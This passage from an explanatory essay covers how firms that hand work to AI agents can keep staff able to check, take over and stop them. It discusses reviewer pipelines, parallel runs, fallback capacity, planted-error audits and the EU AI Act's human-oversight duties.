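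Even if AI explains only part of the decline, a hiring gap has delayed effects. Suppose a firm hires ten juniors a year, each year's group loses a tenth of its remaining members annually, and people need eight years to become good reviewers. Each group then produces about four reviewers. If the firm halves its hiring for four years, its review team doesn't change at first. Starting eight years after the cut, it gets about nine fewer reviewers over four years, and by then it is too late to train more. It can recruit from competitors, unless they all cut hiring too.

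The juniors firms still hire may also learn less from their seniors. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of 13 junior software developers, 12 no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something, because AI told them. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and how the parts of a system should fit together. Firms are least likely to have written these things down, so juniors still need somebody to ask.

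The shortage of reviewers may never happen. Firms will need fewer reviewers if agents become good enough to check each other's work, and a 19 percent shortfall in one age group could reverse with the next hiring boom. But a firm that stops hiring juniors is betting about eight years in advance that there will be no shortage.

### Keeping people able to check and take over

No study seems to have compared firms that took precautions with similar firms that did not, so the evidence for the following measures is indirect.

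The best-supported option is to run the clerks and the agent in parallel before cutting anyone. Commonwealth Bank could undo its mistake within a month because the 45 employees were still there. For the $2.0 million team in the earlier reversal-rule example, three more months of wages would cost $0.5 million. If rebuilding the team would cost $2.0 million, a parallel run with at least a one-in-four chance of preventing a mistaken cut would pay for itself on that saving alone. The run needs to last long enough to include rare cases, such as year-end rebates, and it won't expose errors that the clerks and the agent both make.

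Replacing staff in stages limits the damage from any one mistake. At the Chinese device factory, each departure did more harm in weeks when many people left. But repeated layoffs can drive out more staff, since Trevor and Nyberg's figures suggest that even a tiny layoff sets off most of the extra resignations that a larger one would. A firm would probably do better to hand over the work in stages and cut jobs once, at the end, or shrink by not refilling jobs as people leave.

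Good evidence also supports keeping a few specialists. Supervisors who knew the work kept the aircraft plants going during strikes, and Ford's veterans now train both younger engineers and the company's AI tools. One specialist isn't enough. If each has a 15 percent chance of leaving in a given year, a firm with one has the same chance of losing all its expertise, while a firm with two has about a 2 percent chance. The actual risk with two is somewhat higher, because departures tend to cluster.

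Specialists who see only the cases the agent rejects will gradually forget what an ordinary case looks like. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that isn't possible. After the Polish study, experts also called for regular practice without AI, according to The Decoder. Yet the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they did almost half of their examinations without AI in the second period, so if AI caused the fall, regular practice alone didn't prevent it.

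Practice is still worthwhile for a firm whose staff would otherwise do none of the work. The manufacturer could switch the agent off for one day a month and have its clerks process all the bills, including ordinary ones. Comparing their payments with what the agent would have paid would also test the agent. The exercise would show whether staff still have the other things they need to take over, such as logins and permission to release payments.

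Those people, skills and access make up the firm's fallback capacity, its ability to do the work by hand when the AI system fails. Headcount alone can limit that capacity. If six clerks used to handle 10,000 invoices a month, each processed about 80 per working day. If three clerks remain and the agent fails for a week, they can work at their old speed and process about 1,200 of the roughly 2,400 invoices that arrive. The rest can probably wait, because suppliers expect payment within 30 days. But a customer phone line with half the staff it needs will leave calls unanswered on the first morning.

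Managers can't judge from output who is still able to check the agent's work. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied 10,419 competitive programmers on a practice site that doesn't enforce limits on AI. Programmers who use AI in place of practice can produce the same work as those who use it to practise better, but they differ in skill. Yao's results suggest that qualifying rounds for contests that ban AI separate the two groups, admitting those who used it to practise better. Self-assessment isn't reliable either. In the 2025 METR trial, as Rohde notes, experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up.

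A firm can measure its reviewers' skill by planting errors. Suppose it adds 20 wrong invoices to a month's payments, and reviewers catch 14 of them along with 35 real errors. They catch about 70 percent, so there were probably about 50 real errors and 15 got through. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Bainbridge warned that artificial failures make operators distrust the system, so a firm should use few and tell its reviewers about them.

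Somebody also has to be able to stop the agent. People can do this too readily. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching it to manual. In an office, the greater risk is probably that nobody stops the agent when they should. If a needless stop costs $5,000 in overtime and late fees, and a real fault left running costs $100,000, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 5 percent, so someone who stops the agent ten times and is right once has done well. A manager whose bonus depends on the savings from the agent is a poor choice for deciding when to stop it.

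### The legal duty in the EU

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems in their work to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The systems the Act classes as high-risk include AI that screens job applicants, helps to decide on promotions or dismissals, or assesses whether a person is creditworthy.

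Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override their output and stop them.

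The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. The 2026 amendments moved it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover.

These rules would cover an agent that decides whether people get loans, but almost certainly not one that pays a manufacturer's suppliers, because paying invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act doesn't spell out how overseers should keep their skills or require deployers to keep enough staff to do the work by hand. A bank that appoints former loan officers as overseers in 2027 should meet the competence requirement easily, but it will have more trouble after they retire if nobody hired since has decided on a loan.
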